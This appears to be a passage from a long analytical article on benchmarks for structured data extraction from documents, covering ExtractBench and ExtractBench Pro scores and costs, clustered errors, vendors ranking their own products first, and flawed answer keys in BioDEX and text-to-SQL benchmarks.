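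Truncation explains only a few of these failures. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 41 were empty, 31 had a stray comma that a strict JSON reader rejects, 20 came from a page limit on Anthropic's service, and nine broke off partway. A short program could remove the commas, so the zero on the company filings partly reflects strict formatting rules. Turning on the providers' schema-enforcing modes lowered the share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%, mainly because the providers refused some schemas.

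Some systems have since overcome this problem. The largest schemas in LlamaIndex's benchmark, for tax returns, have more than 1,340 fields. Codex, all three LlamaExtract products and the open model Qwen3.6 35B completed every document with a large schema and scored above 80% on that group. Qwen did so in a single call, while Gemini 3.5 Flash returned nothing even for a schema of 152 fields, so the failures seem to come from particular services and models rather than from the use of a single call.

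The two benchmarks also differ in how they treat missing and invented values. Ferguson and colleagues count hallucinations, where the system gives a value but the key has a blank, separately from omissions, where the key has a value but the field is absent from the output rather than marked as empty. For lists, a model judge pairs the items and reports the unmatched ones as missed or spurious. Value F1 treats an absent field as empty, and inventing a value for a single field lowers the score exactly as much as leaving one out. Precision and recall differ only when whole records are missing or invented. A low value-F1 score on a tax form therefore does not show whether the system tends to invent values or skip them.

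### Complete, valid and wrong

Models also make errors on short texts, where there is nothing to truncate. *LLMStructBench* (Tenckhoff, Koddenbrock and Rodner, 2026) tested 22 open models, with GPT-4o for comparison, on 995 short emails such as sick-leave requests and conference registrations. GPT-4o wrote each email from a completed record, which serves as the answer key, and people checked the results for mismatches.

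The researchers compared a prompt that contained the schema with the same prompt plus a setting that forces the output to fit the schema. Across all the open models, enforcement cut failed outputs from 1,597 to 18, and missing fields and values from 2,879 to 1,169. Wrong or superfluous entries rose from 14,171 to 20,652. Some of that increase must come from outputs that previously failed and now count as flawed, but the number of fully correct outputs also fell slightly, from 7,791 to 7,646. In the DeepSeek-R1 family, enforcement almost eliminated missing values, but nearly every remaining faulty output contained a wrong value, because the models had to fill in the required fields.

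GPT-4o had an F1 of 0.96 on these emails, but its perfect-document rate, the share of documents with no wrong, missing or extra values, was only about 52%. An email holds about six values on average. If each had an independent 96% chance of being right, about 77% of the emails would be perfect. The real figure is lower because this version of F1 gives partial credit for text that is nearly right and some credit for the field names. The models are old, but the arithmetic applies to newer ones. A company that loads records into a database without a human check should care more about the 52% than the 0.96.

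### Pointing to the source

A reviewer can catch wrong values much faster if the output shows where each value came from. ExtractBench scores this as source grounding. At page level, a value counts if it is correct and the system names the right page. At word level, the system must also draw a box around the words, and the overlap between its box and the correct one must be at least half of the total area the two boxes cover. Agentic Plus scored highest on both, with 84.9% at page level and 46.4% at word level. Even the page number alone would save a journalist most of the search through a 400-page police file.

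All the coding agents and single-call models scored zero. These scores are weak evidence of what they can do, because the prompts specified JSON that fits the schema but not page numbers or boxes. A user could add a page-number field to the schema, but nobody tried this in these tests.

### Companies that rank themselves first

LlamaIndex launched Agentic Plus together with the benchmark on which the product came first. Extend and Reducto also sell extraction APIs, and each came first in the test it ran or paid for. Where the three companies' tests overlap, their results differ widely.

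| Product | LlamaIndex's test (value F1, over 50 pages) | Extend's test (average accuracy) | Reducto's test (recall on finished documents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LlamaIndex Agentic Plus | 94.4% | – | – |
| LlamaIndex Agentic | 78.6% | 34.7% | 77.5% |
| Extend | 51.3% | 99.2% | 92.7% |
| Reducto | 92.0% | 97.4% | 99.6% |

Some disagreement is natural because the documents, measures and settings differ. Extend's 51.3% may largely reflect ten runs that timed out. Its precision and recall on the long documents were almost equal, which suggests that it lost whole documents rather than parts of lists. The most credible entries are those that a company published against its own interest. Reducto came second in both of its rivals' columns, and neither rival had a reason to favor it.

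When every system in the pool makes the same mistake on a business document, the mistake goes into the answer key, because people see only the disputed values. A system that reads the page correctly then loses a point. Systems in the pool also have an advantage, since they match the key on every value they agreed on. LlamaIndex writes that it trusts no extractor's output alone, "ours included", which suggests that its own product was in the pool. To catch shared mistakes, micro1 had annotators check a sample of the values on which its two drafting models agreed. The synthetic lists and the human-checked forms are much less exposed to such mistakes. On the 98 energy documents, which are mostly such forms, Agentic Plus scored 95.0% and Codex 94.1%.

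LlamaIndex has also opened a public leaderboard on Kaggle, a machine-learning competition site, where outsiders can submit systems. This lets others check the scores, though all systems are still scored against the same answer key.

A two-point lead may disappear after a small change in the documents. Reducto's *Introducing BenchBench* reports a test of eight parsers, programs that turn a page into text and tables before extraction. Reducto ran them on up to 500 pages from each of 12 public benchmarks, then again after tilting the pages by two to four degrees, as a careless scan might. The typical score fell by only 2.2%, but first place changed on six of the 12 benchmarks. Strict scoring contributes to this. One parser kept every number in a statistical table but got zero because it put the standard errors in the same cells as the coefficients. When Reducto used its own model judge instead,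 first place changed on only two benchmarks. Reducto concedes that it sells a parser, wrote the judge and wins most comparisons under it.

ExtractBench also includes tilted pages, in its 38 degraded copies. Agentic Plus scored 95.9% on these copies and Codex scored 81.0%. On one of them, a list of parties to a bankruptcy, Codex ran words together and garbled email addresses. Exact matching counts a name without its spaces as wrong. The degraded copies account for about three-quarters of Agentic Plus's two-point overall lead. On the other 332 documents, its lead is roughly half a point, which would disappear if its score fell from 100% to zero on two of them.

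## ExtractBench Pro: rules and definitions scattered through a document

By late 2026 the leading extraction systems scored above 95% on most existing benchmarks, including the July one from Zhang and colleagues. Four of the five people who built that benchmark at LlamaIndex have since built a harder one there, *ExtractBench Pro* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026). They ran 18 system configurations on 100 synthetic documents, with 2,622 pages and 144,141 values to return. The text is often easy to read, but a rule, definition or correction elsewhere in the document decides which of several plausible values is right.

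### A note on page 2

One document imitates a 13F, the report in which large American investment managers list their holdings. It has 3,986 fields, including the value of the holding in Aveling Power S A. The company appears in the original table on page 5 and in the tables of three later amendments, on pages 14, 23 and 32. Under Note 2 on page 2, an amendment of the type "restatement" replaces the earlier tables in full. The restatement box is checked on the cover of the third amendment, on page 30, so the correct value is the one on page 32, 164,865.

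A system that ignores the restatement and uses the original table returns 181,170. That number appears on page 5 next to the right company name, so a reviewer who followed the source link would approve it. The same error leaves many other outdated holdings in the list and makes 308 of the 3,986 fields wrong, but the document would still score about 92%.

ExtractBench Pro has 22 documents in a group called "interpretation rules". Documents in another group, "custom terminology", give familiar words a meaning specific to the document. In one hotel statement, an escrow company uses a Gift form to book for 30 clients. But under a rule on page 22, any company booking for 11 or more clients counts as "hosted", whatever the form, and the schema classifies hosted bookings as business-bought. A model that misses this rule gets 27 of 168 fields wrong.

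In the conditional aggregation group, the system has to calculate the answer. One example is a television report whose weekly total of audience points counts at most two points per advertising slot. A program with 26 raw points and ten slots therefore contributes only 20. With all the caps applied, the station's own programs contribute 192 points and two sub-channel programs add 27 and 35, for a total of 254. Missing the cap on the 26-point program makes 21 of the document's 35 fields wrong.

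The remaining groups depend on pictures. A water company's network diagram places a zone in one district, but a maintenance record on another page shows that crews later opened one valve and closed another, which moved the zone's 51 accounts to the neighboring district. On a drilling report's vibration charts, the system must count the cells above 15 g, the limit for that class of tool, and ignore a generic 30 g alarm. The last group consists of seven charts that would be several meters long if printed. On one of them, a gamma-ray curve runs off the right edge and returns from the left on a second scale, so a point that seems to be between 60 and 75 is actually between 210 and 225.

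As with the long lists in the July test, a coding agent wrote the program that lays out each document, so the researchers know the correct values in advance. In ExtractBench Pro, the program also invents the records and computes the totals. The main remaining risk is a rule that people can reasonably read in two ways. Zhang and colleagues accept more than one answer when the printed instructions support more than one reading, and they often discovered the extra readings only when trial systems returned answers based on them.

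### Scores and costs

The main measure is the perfect-document rate, the share of documents that a system extracts without any error. This is strict, because one wrong value among 5,000 counts the same as an empty output.

Ten of the 18 configurations were coding agents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and eight were extraction APIs. Each had up to three hours per document. The table shows some of these configurations. The last column is calculated from the costs Zhang and colleagues list for each group and leaves out the seven long charts.

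| System | Perfect documents | Value F1 | Perfect within 30 minutes | Cost per page | Cost per page without long charts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 5.5 (agent) | 61% | 93.1% | 51% | 41.2¢ | 9¢ |
| Codex with GPT-6 Astra (agent) | 59% | 96.3% | 59% | 95.2¢ | 17¢ |
| LlamaExtract Agentic Plus, Max Effort (API) | 56% | 92.7% | 56% | 36.6¢ | 14¢ |
| Datalab Accurate (API) | 42% | 82.5% | 42% | 7.3¢ | 5¢ |
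| LlamaExtract Agentic (API) | 38% | 80.6% | 38% | 3.1¢ | 3¢ |
| Claude Code with Sonnet 5.5 (agent) | 34% | 86.8% | 33% | 20.0¢ | 5¢ |
| Extend Operator (API) | 34% | 73.9% | 34% | 9.9¢ | 10¢ |
| Reducto Deep (API) | 1% | 58.4% | 1% | 6.2¢ | 6¢ |

Opus extracts the most documents perfectly, but Astra scores higher on value F1 because it loses an average of about 9 points on the documents it gets wrong, while Opus loses about 18.

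Zhang and colleagues conclude that the best agents are more accurate than the extraction APIs but cost more per page. Opus costs more only because of the seven long charts. Each chart is a single page, and Opus cost an average of $4.67 per chart, against $3.32 for LlamaExtract's top tier and $11.39 for Astra. Every document counts equally in the average, so those seven pages account for about four-fifths of Opus's cost figure. On the other 93 documents, Opus was about a third cheaper than LlamaExtract's top tier and extracted 60 perfectly, compared with LlamaExtract's 56. The last column is therefore the relevant one for a buyer who never handles meter-long charts.

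Zhang and colleagues excluded models that answer in a single call, citing context and output limits. They had some reason to, since two leading models finished only about half of the long documents in micro1's test. But 57 of the 100 documents in ExtractBench Pro are in the aggregation, diagram and chart groups, which average about 72 values per document, and an answer of that size fits easily in one call. Running single calls on those groups would have shown how much of the agents' score comes from their tools rather than the model.

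### Errors that come by the hundred

The interpretation-rules group averages about 5,500 values per document. If a system got each value right 99.9% of the time, and its errors were independent, its chance of a perfect document of that length would be

0.999^5,500 ≈ 0.4%

Opus, LlamaExtract's top tier and Google's Gemini Hydrogen each extracted 8 of the 22 documents (36%) perfectly. Systems are more likely to get short documents entirely right, but that can't explain the result. Opus had a value F1 of 97.5% in this group. At that accuracy, independent errors would leave 36% of documents perfect only if a typical document had about 40 values.

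The errors must therefore cluster. A system either applies the restatement note or ignores it, and that choice determines the values of 308 fields. Errors also cluster in the aggregation group, which has only about 34 values per document. Astra's value F1 there was 89.3%, which would give about 2% perfect documents if errors were independent, but 8 of its 12 documents were perfect. Some of the clustering comes from outright failures. Google's Gemini Argon failed on 30 documents, which lowered its average value F1 to 61.8%, although its median was 93.1%.

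Human errors cluster too. *Development of a data collection and management system in West Africa* reports that staff at a site called Dangassa, who typed in roughly 1,000 values per participant, got 1.54% of the values wrong. If those errors had been spread evenly, practically every record would have had some, but 56% had none.

Because the errors are clustered, a reviewer should probably start by listing the document's rules and testing whether the output follows each one, rather than by checking random values. In the holdings report, a reviewer who picks 30 values at random has about a 91% chance of picking at least one of the 308 wrong ones, but will recognize it as wrong only after reading Note 2. When the output breaks a rule, one correction can fix hundreds of values.

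### What the agents did

Zhang and colleagues saved the agents' tool calls, programs and intermediate results. For a document about a group of investment funds, Astra transcribed the ownership links from handwritten diagrams, took the funding amounts from tables, and wrote a program that passed each contribution through the ownership structure using exact decimal arithmetic. For a scanned construction chart, it straightened the image, traced the lines for each activity, matched their ends to the week and distance rulers, and computed where the lines crossed.

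The agents' common failure was to misinterpret a rule at one step, such as which items belong in a total, and then calculate correctly from the wrong starting point. In one election packet, short ballots count toward a district's total but not toward its valid ballots. GPT-6.1 Sol, run at its lowest effort setting, overcounted valid ballots in every district by between 1,816 and 2,573. On a betting account, it was off by exactly one on 29 of 58 lines, which is consistent with confusing two ways of writing odds. These examples come from the documents on which the systems disagreed most, so they don't show how common each error is.

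In *The Last Mile of Coding Agents for Long-Document Tasks*, Lin, Low and colleagues (2026), from the University of Illinois and the clinical-trial software company Medidata, tested nine models in coding agents on 150 public clinical trial protocols with a median length of 122 pages. They counted errors and logged which pages each agent opened. With one exception, the seven strongest agents opened at least 84.8% of the pages they needed on every task. Opening more of them didn't help. On the tables that schedule patients' tests, Opus 4.6 opened 96.0% of the needed pages and scored 54.7%, while GPT-6 Astra opened 84.8% and scored 86.8%.

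Among failing runs on the lists of criteria for who may join a trial, 88% had copying errors. Across the nine agents, 308 nearly verbatim criteria had an altered number and 167 had an altered comparison, such as "more than 100 meters" for "at least 100 meters". Some other errors came from a convention the agents didn't know. The agents often found the right patient visits but described them with categories outside the required standard. No agent recovered more than 23.2% of the visits, though that figure comes from only three protocols.

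Lin and colleagues reduced both weaknesses by splitting up the work. They gave Qwen3.8-27B, an open model that runs on a local server, a written guide to the conventions of each task. For most tasks, a fresh session then audited the draft against the protocol and listed errors for the agent to fix. With the guide and the audit, the share of visits recovered rose by 59 points, to 65.2%. The audit alone raised F1 on the criteria for joining the study from 72.2% to 82.3%, but it did not improve naming of the disease under study. Lin and colleagues built this system and excluded the protocols used to develop it from the final test.

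ExtractBench Pro also scores the coding agents on source links. Unlike in July, the agents were prompted to return a page and a box for each value. Astra had the best score of any system, 72.2%, against 66.2% for LlamaExtract's top tier, and Opus scored 60.3%. These scores cover the 81 documents that have marked sources and use July's rule for boxes. Every agent scored lowest on the long charts, where the best reached 27.7%. The agents also struggled with calculated values, often citing a printed label or nothing. A correct citation for the television total, for example, must include the audience figures, the advertising slots and the rule that capped them.

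### Where extraction APIs keep up

The table gives the number of perfect documents in each group.

| Group | Documents | Average values per document | Opus 5.5 | GPT-6 Astra | LlamaExtract top tier | Datalab |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretation rules | 22 | 5,513 | 8 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Custom terminology | 14 | 1,089 | 10 | 9 | 12 | 11 |
| Conditional aggregation | 12 | 34 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 8 |
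| Relational diagrams | 20 | 117 | 18 | 16 | 14 | 4 |
| Charts and maps | 25 | 54 | 20 | 16 | 18 | 15 |
| Long single pages | 7 | 501 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The APIs do well when the rules and values are mostly text. On terminology, Datalab got 11 of 14 documents completely right at 2.6 cents a page, and LlamaExtract's 3.1-cent tier matched it. Both beat Opus and Astra, but only by one or two documents. Datalab also tied Astra on aggregation at less than a quarter of the cost.

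The systems differ more clearly on diagrams. Apart from LlamaExtract's top tier, no API extracted more than 7 of the 20 diagram documents perfectly. That tier may not be much of an exception, because it works somewhat like an agent. LlamaIndex's *Getting Started* describes Agentic Plus as putting "more iterative effort" into the result, and Max Effort as a further setting for demanding tasks.

Some of the zeros on the seven long charts have little to do with understanding. Datalab rejected two of the charts because they were more than 7,200 pixels wide, and Extend returned blanks for all seven. Reducto got only one document in 100 perfect, which is more surprising because it came second in both of its rivals' earlier tests. On an investor report with up to 52 revenue rows per company, it returned one or two rows per company. The version tested here cost 6.2 cents a page and the one in LlamaIndex's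 July test cost at least 38 cents, so they are probably quite different products.

The systems also fail on different documents. Opus, Astra and LlamaExtract's top tier each extracted at most 61 documents perfectly, but 84 were extracted perfectly by at least one of the three, and 91 by at least one of all 18 configurations. To benefit from this, a company would need to know in advance which system to use for each document, and the group scores are a rough guide at best.

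### How much the 61% means

While building the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues ran pilot systems on every document. They aimed for tasks that few or none of the pilots extracted perfectly, and when a task was too easy, they made it harder and tried again. The 61% therefore reflects how hard they chose to make the documents, and a company shouldn't expect to correct 39% of its ordinary invoices.

This kind of selection can also distort the ranking, because some of the pilot systems later competed. Li (2026), in *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?*, measured this effect on benchmarks that discard questions most of a panel of models can answer. Each panel model helps remove questions it answers correctly and keep those it fails, so its vote can only lower its score. With panels of eight, the loss was 4.1 points on a coding benchmark and 6.5 on a general knowledge test. With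 a panel of 96, the loss on the coding benchmark fell to 0.4 points. When Li graded the same models on answers they gave in another prompt format, about a third of the loss remained.

The pilots for ExtractBench Pro didn't vote under a fixed rule, and the size of the bias there is unknown. If it is similar to Li's, it is larger than the two-point gap between Opus and Astra. It may also affect models related to the pilots. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) warned that a filtered test can be unfairly hard for models built on the same base as the filtering model. The bias would also have hurt any pilot from LlamaExtract, so it doesn't necessarily favor LlamaIndex.

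The effort setting mattered more than the choice among the top models. In the main comparison, Astra ran at its highest setting, Opus at medium and GPT-6.1 Sol at its lowest. In a separate experiment with a one-hour limit, Zhang and colleagues varied the setting for three models. Sonnet 5.5 got 33% of documents perfect at medium effort and 64% at extra high, for 43 cents a page. GPT-6.1 Terra went from 11% at low effort to 55%, and Sol from 13% to 48%. Sonnet's 64% contradicts the paper's abstract, which gives 61% as the maximum. Existing models could probably score higher still, because nobody ran Opus above medium and the test didn't include Claude Fable 5.2, the model with the highest pass rate on the medical records.

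The ranking of the top systems depends on the time limit, because the July benchmark gave zero to any run longer than 30 minutes. Under that limit, Opus falls from first place (61%) to third (51%), while Astra stays at 59% and LlamaExtract's top tier at 56%. Opus's value F1 also drops from 93.1% to 75.4%, so at least 18 of its 100 runs must have taken longer than 30 minutes. The limit matters to a company with a customer waiting, but not to one that processes documents overnight.

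Even without these complications, the top three are too close to rank. A rate of 61% on 100 documents has a standard error of √(0.61 × 0.39 / 100), or 4.9 points. Zhang and colleagues report only one result per system and document, so the variation between runs is unknown. Narrow leads are common in this field. Reducto found that on nine of 12 parsing benchmarks, the winner's margin was smaller than the typical loss from slightly tilting the pages. The 19-point gap between Opus and Datalab is much more reliable.

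LlamaIndex sells LlamaExtract, one of the ranked products, and its commercial interest is easier to see in the choice of entries than in the scores. The ranking includes four tiers of LlamaExtract but only the flagship tier of each rival API. Three LlamaExtract tiers are among the five systems that no other system beats on both price and perfect-document rate, but the rivals' cheaper tiers could not qualify because they were not included.

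To test whether the documents look real, Zhang and colleagues showed six volunteers pairs of pages, one from the benchmark and one submitted by a customer, and asked which was real. The volunteers picked correctly 37.9% of the time. The paper presents this as a good result because it is below the 50% expected from guessing, but the volunteers could also abstain, so 50% is the wrong baseline. They also judged only single pages, and the documents are more likely to be unrealistic in how many traps each one contains.

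Nobody measured how many of these documents a careful person would get entirely right. In *Text data extraction for a prospective, research-focused data mart*, people who copied 1,100 values from lung test reports made six errors (about 0.5%), five of them typing slips. Copying a value is much easier than applying a note on page 2 to a table on page 32, so that error rate is a poor guide to how people would do here.

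## Drug reactions in medical papers: when the answer key is wrong

Unlike the synthetic documents in ExtractBench Pro, real documents do not come with an answer key. People have to write one, and the easiest way to get one is to reuse something they have already written for another purpose. BioDEX, a benchmark built on medical papers, takes its key from drug safety reports. Most systems score between 0.2 and 0.4 out of 1 on BioDEX, and a 2026 audit attributes most of the shortfall to problems with the key.

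### Safety reports as an answer key

The US Food and Drug Administration requires drug companies to search medical papers for side effects and report them. Company specialists read each relevant paper and fill in a report with the patient's age and sex, the drugs taken and the adverse reactions. They choose the reactions from MedDRA, a standard dictionary with about 24,300 reaction terms. *BioDEX* (D'Oosterlinck, Remy and colleagues, 2023) matched these reports to papers by title. Its collection has 65,648 papers and 256,240 reports, far more than a research team could realistically annotate from scratch.

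In the version of the task that later studies use, a system reads a paper and returns a ranked list of the adverse reactions it describes. The system has to choose among 24,300 MedDRA terms, some of which are close to synonyms, such as hepatotoxicity and drug-induced liver injury. Length is not the main difficulty, because the typical full paper has only about 5,000 tokens.

The specialists who wrote the reports had a different task from the one in the benchmark. A company searches for papers that name its own drugs, and several companies may report on the same paper. A specialist reporting on one drug probably has little reason to list a reaction to another drug.

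D'Oosterlinck and colleagues compared reports on the same paper and found an F1 of 72.0%, against 24.3% for two reports picked at random. These figures also cover the patient's sex and whether the event was serious, which together carry a third of the weight and are easy to get right. If two reports nearly always match on those, their agreement on drugs and reactions is only about 60%.

### Rank-precision

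The usual score for the ranked list is rank-precision at 5, or RP@5. D'Oosterlinck, Khattab and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning for Extreme Multi-Label Classification*, define it for one paper as follows, and the benchmark score is the average over papers:

RP@5 = (true reactions among the first five answers) / (the smaller of 5 and the number of true reactions)

If the key lists three reactions and two of them are among the system's first five answers, the score is 2/3. If the key lists eight reactions and four of the first five answers are right, the score is 4/5. Dividing by five or the number of reactions in the key, whichever is smaller, makes a perfect score possible for every paper. Plain precision over five answers could never exceed 3/5 for a paper with three reactions.

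A system can make some errors and still get a perfect RP@5 score of 1. For a paper with three true reactions, it can list all three in its first five answers along with two wrong ones. For a paper with eight, it can miss three as long as its first five answers are correct. The median paper in BioDEX has three reactions in the answer key, and about one in twenty has 14 or more.

### Low scores and home advantage

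Comparing each of 250 papers with every MedDRA term would take more than six million model calls. To avoid this, Shankar and colleagues had the model list the medical conditions in each paper. They then kept only the MedDRA terms that resembled a listed condition and whose words all appeared in the paper. The model checked each remaining term against the paper and ranked those it accepted. This pipeline scored 0.281.

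They compared it with LOTUS, another system for running operators with a language model, and rebuilt the LOTUS pipeline to use the same small model. The rebuilt version scored 0.213, but it was probably weaker than the original because it ranked the terms by similarity of wording instead of asking the model to rank them. *Semantic Operators* (2024), the LOTUS paper, reports 0.289 with a larger model and a ranking step.

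The 80% gain at the top of the range that Shankar and colleagues advertise also comes from this test. The gain is in RP@25, which is close to recall because few papers have as many as 25 reactions. DocETL scored 0.371 and the rebuilt LOTUS 0.206. A simple program that searched each paper for the exact MedDRA terms, without a language model, scored 0.262, so DocETL's gain over that program was about 42%.

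Other teams have since run DocETL on BioDEX. *Abacus* (2025) presents an optimizer for a system called Palimpzest, and *iPDB* (2026) adds language-model operators to a database. *Multi-Objective Agentic Rewrites for Unstructured Data Processing* (Wei, Shankar and colleagues, 2025) presents MOAR, DocETL's newer optimizer, which tries many versions of a pipeline and keeps the best. The table gives RP@5 in each test. For LOTUS and Palimpzest, the last row uses the better of two versions.

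| Test | DocETL | LOTUS | Palimpzest | iPDB | MOAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shankar and colleagues | 0.281 | 0.213 | – | – | – |
| *Abacus* | 0.193 | 0.216 | 0.261 | – | – |
| *iPDB*, with o4-mini | 0.160 | – | 0.216 | 0.296 | – |
| *iPDB*, with Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.221 | – | 0.283 | 0.265 | – |
| Wei and colleagues | 0.247 | 0.260 | 0.296 | – | 0.370 |

In every row but one, the testing team's own system scored highest. DocETL's score ranges from 0.160 to 0.281 depending on who ran it, with which model and on which papers. Abacus's developers repeated their test ten times on different sets of 250 papers, and DocETL's score had a standard deviation of 0.032, so a lead of 0.03 in a single run is weak evidence that one system is better.

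MOAR's 0.370 is the highest score in the table. The runner-up in that test, at 0.333, was an agent that simply switched the model to GPT-5 and gave it each paper with the full list of reactions in one call. (Wei and colleagues give the average BioDEX document as 71,151 words, which probably includes that list.)

Two results from 2024 make all these scores look odd. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues scored 0.204 by ignoring the paper and always listing the most common reactions, about as well as some of the systems in the table. They also trained FLAN-T5-Large, a small Google model from 2022, on about 11,500 BioDEX examples. When they sampled ten answers per paper and took a majority vote, it scored 0.429, well above MOAR. The test papers differ, but FLAN-T5-Large is surely worse at reading medical papers than any model MOAR could use, and its advantage came from training on the same kind of answers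 as those in the key. The 2023 study had found the same pattern, with FLAN-T5 far ahead of GPT-4 on reactions and level with it on sex and seriousness. The researchers suspected that the trained model had learned the reports' terminology and which reactions come up most often.

### The audit of 50 papers

Shankar and colleagues had already noticed, when they read through their results, that some reactions in the answer key were nowhere in the medical paper and that some DocETL had correctly found were missing from the key. They suspected that the quality of the data was limiting every system's performance.

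In a 2026 revision of the MOAR paper, Wei and colleagues measured errors in the answer key by having GPT-5 reread 50 papers and judge the disagreements between MOAR's output and the key.

| Disagreement | Total | Key was wrong | MOAR was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MOAR listed a reaction that is not in the key | 192 | 184 | 8 |
| The key has a reaction that MOAR did not list | 132 | 37 | 95 |

With the key corrected, MOAR's score on these papers rose from 37.9% to 97.5%.

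MOAR found a smaller share of the reactions than its new score of 97.5% suggests, since 95 misses were real. The counts fit an audit of MOAR's first five answers for each paper, 250 in all. In that case, 58 answers matched the original key and another 184 were right, for a total of 242. Adding the 95 real misses gives 337 true reactions, of which MOAR found 72%. The original key contained 153 of the 337, or fewer than half. RP@5 doesn't reflect most of the misses because MOAR needs only five right answers for a perfect score on a paper with more than five true reactions.

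GPT-5 was the auditor and had also written MOAR's rewrites, so the audit and the rewrites may both rely on the same loose definition of an adverse reaction. For example, a paper may mention seizures because the drug caused them or because the patient was taking the drug to prevent them, and only the first is an adverse reaction. Models that grade other models also have known biases. People checked 50 of GPT-5's 324 verdicts. Even if they had found no mistakes, an error rate of up to about 6% would be plausible.

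Jin and Zhu (2026), in *Pervasive Annotation Errors Break Text-to-SQL Benchmarks and Leaderboards*, had an AI reviewer search another benchmark's answer key for errors. SQL experts checked every finding and rejected 17%. As a rough estimate, if GPT-5 were wrong as often about the 184 reactions it accepted, 31 of them would be removed, and MOAR's score would still be at least 84%. The finding that the answer key caused most of the low score is therefore fairly safe, even if GPT-5 was careless.

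The corrected score is much less useful for comparing systems. Wei and colleagues audited only MOAR's output and report no corrected scores for its rivals. All 184 added reactions come from MOAR's own lists, so the corrected key favors MOAR. Suppose the original key for a paper has reactions A, B and C. MOAR lists A, B, D, E and F, and the auditor finds D, E and F in the paper and adds them to the key. All five of MOAR's reactions now count as correct. A rival lists A, B, C, G and H, which are also all in the paper, but only three count as correct because nobody checked G and H.

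A fairer audit would pool the answers from all the systems, hide which system gave each one, and have people judge every reaction in the pool. Since MOAR's answers were nearly all correct, the other systems' answers may have been too, so nobody knows whether MOAR would still come first.

MOAR also chose its pipeline by scoring candidates against the original key on 40 sample papers, so some of its lead on that key could come from learning the key's labeling patterns, as FLAN-T5 apparently did. DocETL's original optimizer used a model, not the key, to judge its candidates.

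### Re-scoring every system

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) reviews early work on errors in test sets, a problem researchers have known about for years. A 2020 study of CoNLL-2003, a standard test of finding names in text, found about as many errors in the answer key as the best models made. In 2021, Northcutt and colleagues showed that correcting label errors could reorder the rankings on widely used benchmarks. Errors in the key do little harm while systems make far more mistakes than the annotators did, but they start to determine which system ranks first once the systems get close to the key's own accuracy.

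Jin and Zhu's study of text-to-SQL, where a system turns a plain-English question into a database query, is the best model for what a BioDEX audit should do next. One question in the BIRD benchmark asks about enrollment in grades 1 through 12, but the answer key's query uses the "K-12" column, which includes kindergarten. Jin and Zhu, who count ambiguous questions as errors, found errors in 52.8% of a 498-question BIRD set and in 62.8% of 121 examples from another benchmark, Spider 2.0-Snow. An earlier audit of the same BIRD set found errors in 32.3%, so a key's measured error rate also depends on who does the audit and under what rule.

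They then corrected a random sample of 100 BIRD questions and ran all 16 open-source systems from the leaderboard on both versions. Relative changes in score ranged from −7% to +31%, and systems moved by up to nine places. One system, CHESS, rose from 62% to 81%, and from seventh place to first. The ranking on the original 100 questions correlated strongly with the ranking on the full set (0.85) but weakly with the ranking on the corrected questions (0.32, which could be due to chance with 16 systems).

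The large correlation shows how a bad key can look reliable. Systems that do well on one part of a benchmark also do well on another, but the two parts may contain the same kinds of mistake. *SALUS* (2026), which estimates a 37% error rate in BIRD's full development set, found that pairs of systems with almost tied scores kept the same order on BIRD's hidden test set far more often than chance would predict. Small but real differences in skill could explain this, but so could a tendency to make the same mistakes as the annotators.

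*Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) re-scored 103 image-recognition models on a single set of corrected answers. On ImageNet-A, a collection of deliberately difficult photographs, the model judges missed almost all the errors that a human annotator found. Correcting the key with the judges' answers changed the best model's accuracy by only 0.4 points. GPT-5 could have made the same mistake on the medical papers by leaving false entries in the key, and it could also have approved too many of MOAR's answers.

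Document benchmarks also contain wrong labels. In RVL-CDIP, systems sort scanned pages into types such as letter or invoice. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) reports that removing wrongly labeled pages cuts the test set from 40,000 pages to 35,280, and that removing duplicates instead leaves 25,923.

### Double annotation and adjudication

The standard protection against a bad key is to have two people annotate each document separately. They compare results, and an expert or a larger group settles the differences, a step called adjudication. If each annotator misses 10% of the reactions in a paper, and their misses are independent, both will miss only 1%. BioDEX doesn't do this. A paper may have several reports, but for the 2023 task the researchers picked one at random as the key.

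The comparison also gives a measure of how well defined the task is. Raw agreement can mislead when most answers are "no". Suppose two annotators go through a list of candidate reactions and each accepts 10% of them. Even if both were guessing, they would agree 82% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9). Cohen's kappa removes this chance agreement:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

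If the annotators agree on 90% of the candidates, kappa is only (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.44. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa measures the same thing for three or more annotators. When annotators write lists freely, there is no fixed set of candidates to reject, so researchers often compute the F1 of one list against the other, as D'Oosterlinck and colleagues did with the safety reports.

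Philippov and colleagues used a careful version of this procedure on a test in which a system must pick the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence. A panel of models first flagged suspicious items. Three professional lexicographers then reviewed each one independently, and a label changed only if at least two of them agreed. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 unanswerable items. Agreement among the lexicographers on the hard items was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.537. The researchers published every reviewer's choice, so others can see which labels were decided by a two-to-one vote.

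Using models to choose which items reviewers check saves a lot of work, but reviewers never see a mistake that every model shares. The voted keys in LlamaIndex's July benchmark have the same weakness. A 2020 study of TACRED, a benchmark about relations between people and organizations, sent reviewers a control sample as well as the items the models chose, which lets researchers estimate how many errors the selection missed.

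Double annotation doesn't catch mistakes that both annotators make. BIRD's creators used it, followed by expert review, but the kindergarten error survived. Spider 2.0's team corrected 45% of its examples in a first round of checks and another 5% in a second, but Jin and Zhu still found errors in most of the examples they examined. Annotators may agree only because they all followed the same bad instruction. Jin and Zhu therefore had two people review each example that their AI reviewer flagged, and all four authors settled the disagreements. They then searched by hand for more errors of the same kinds.

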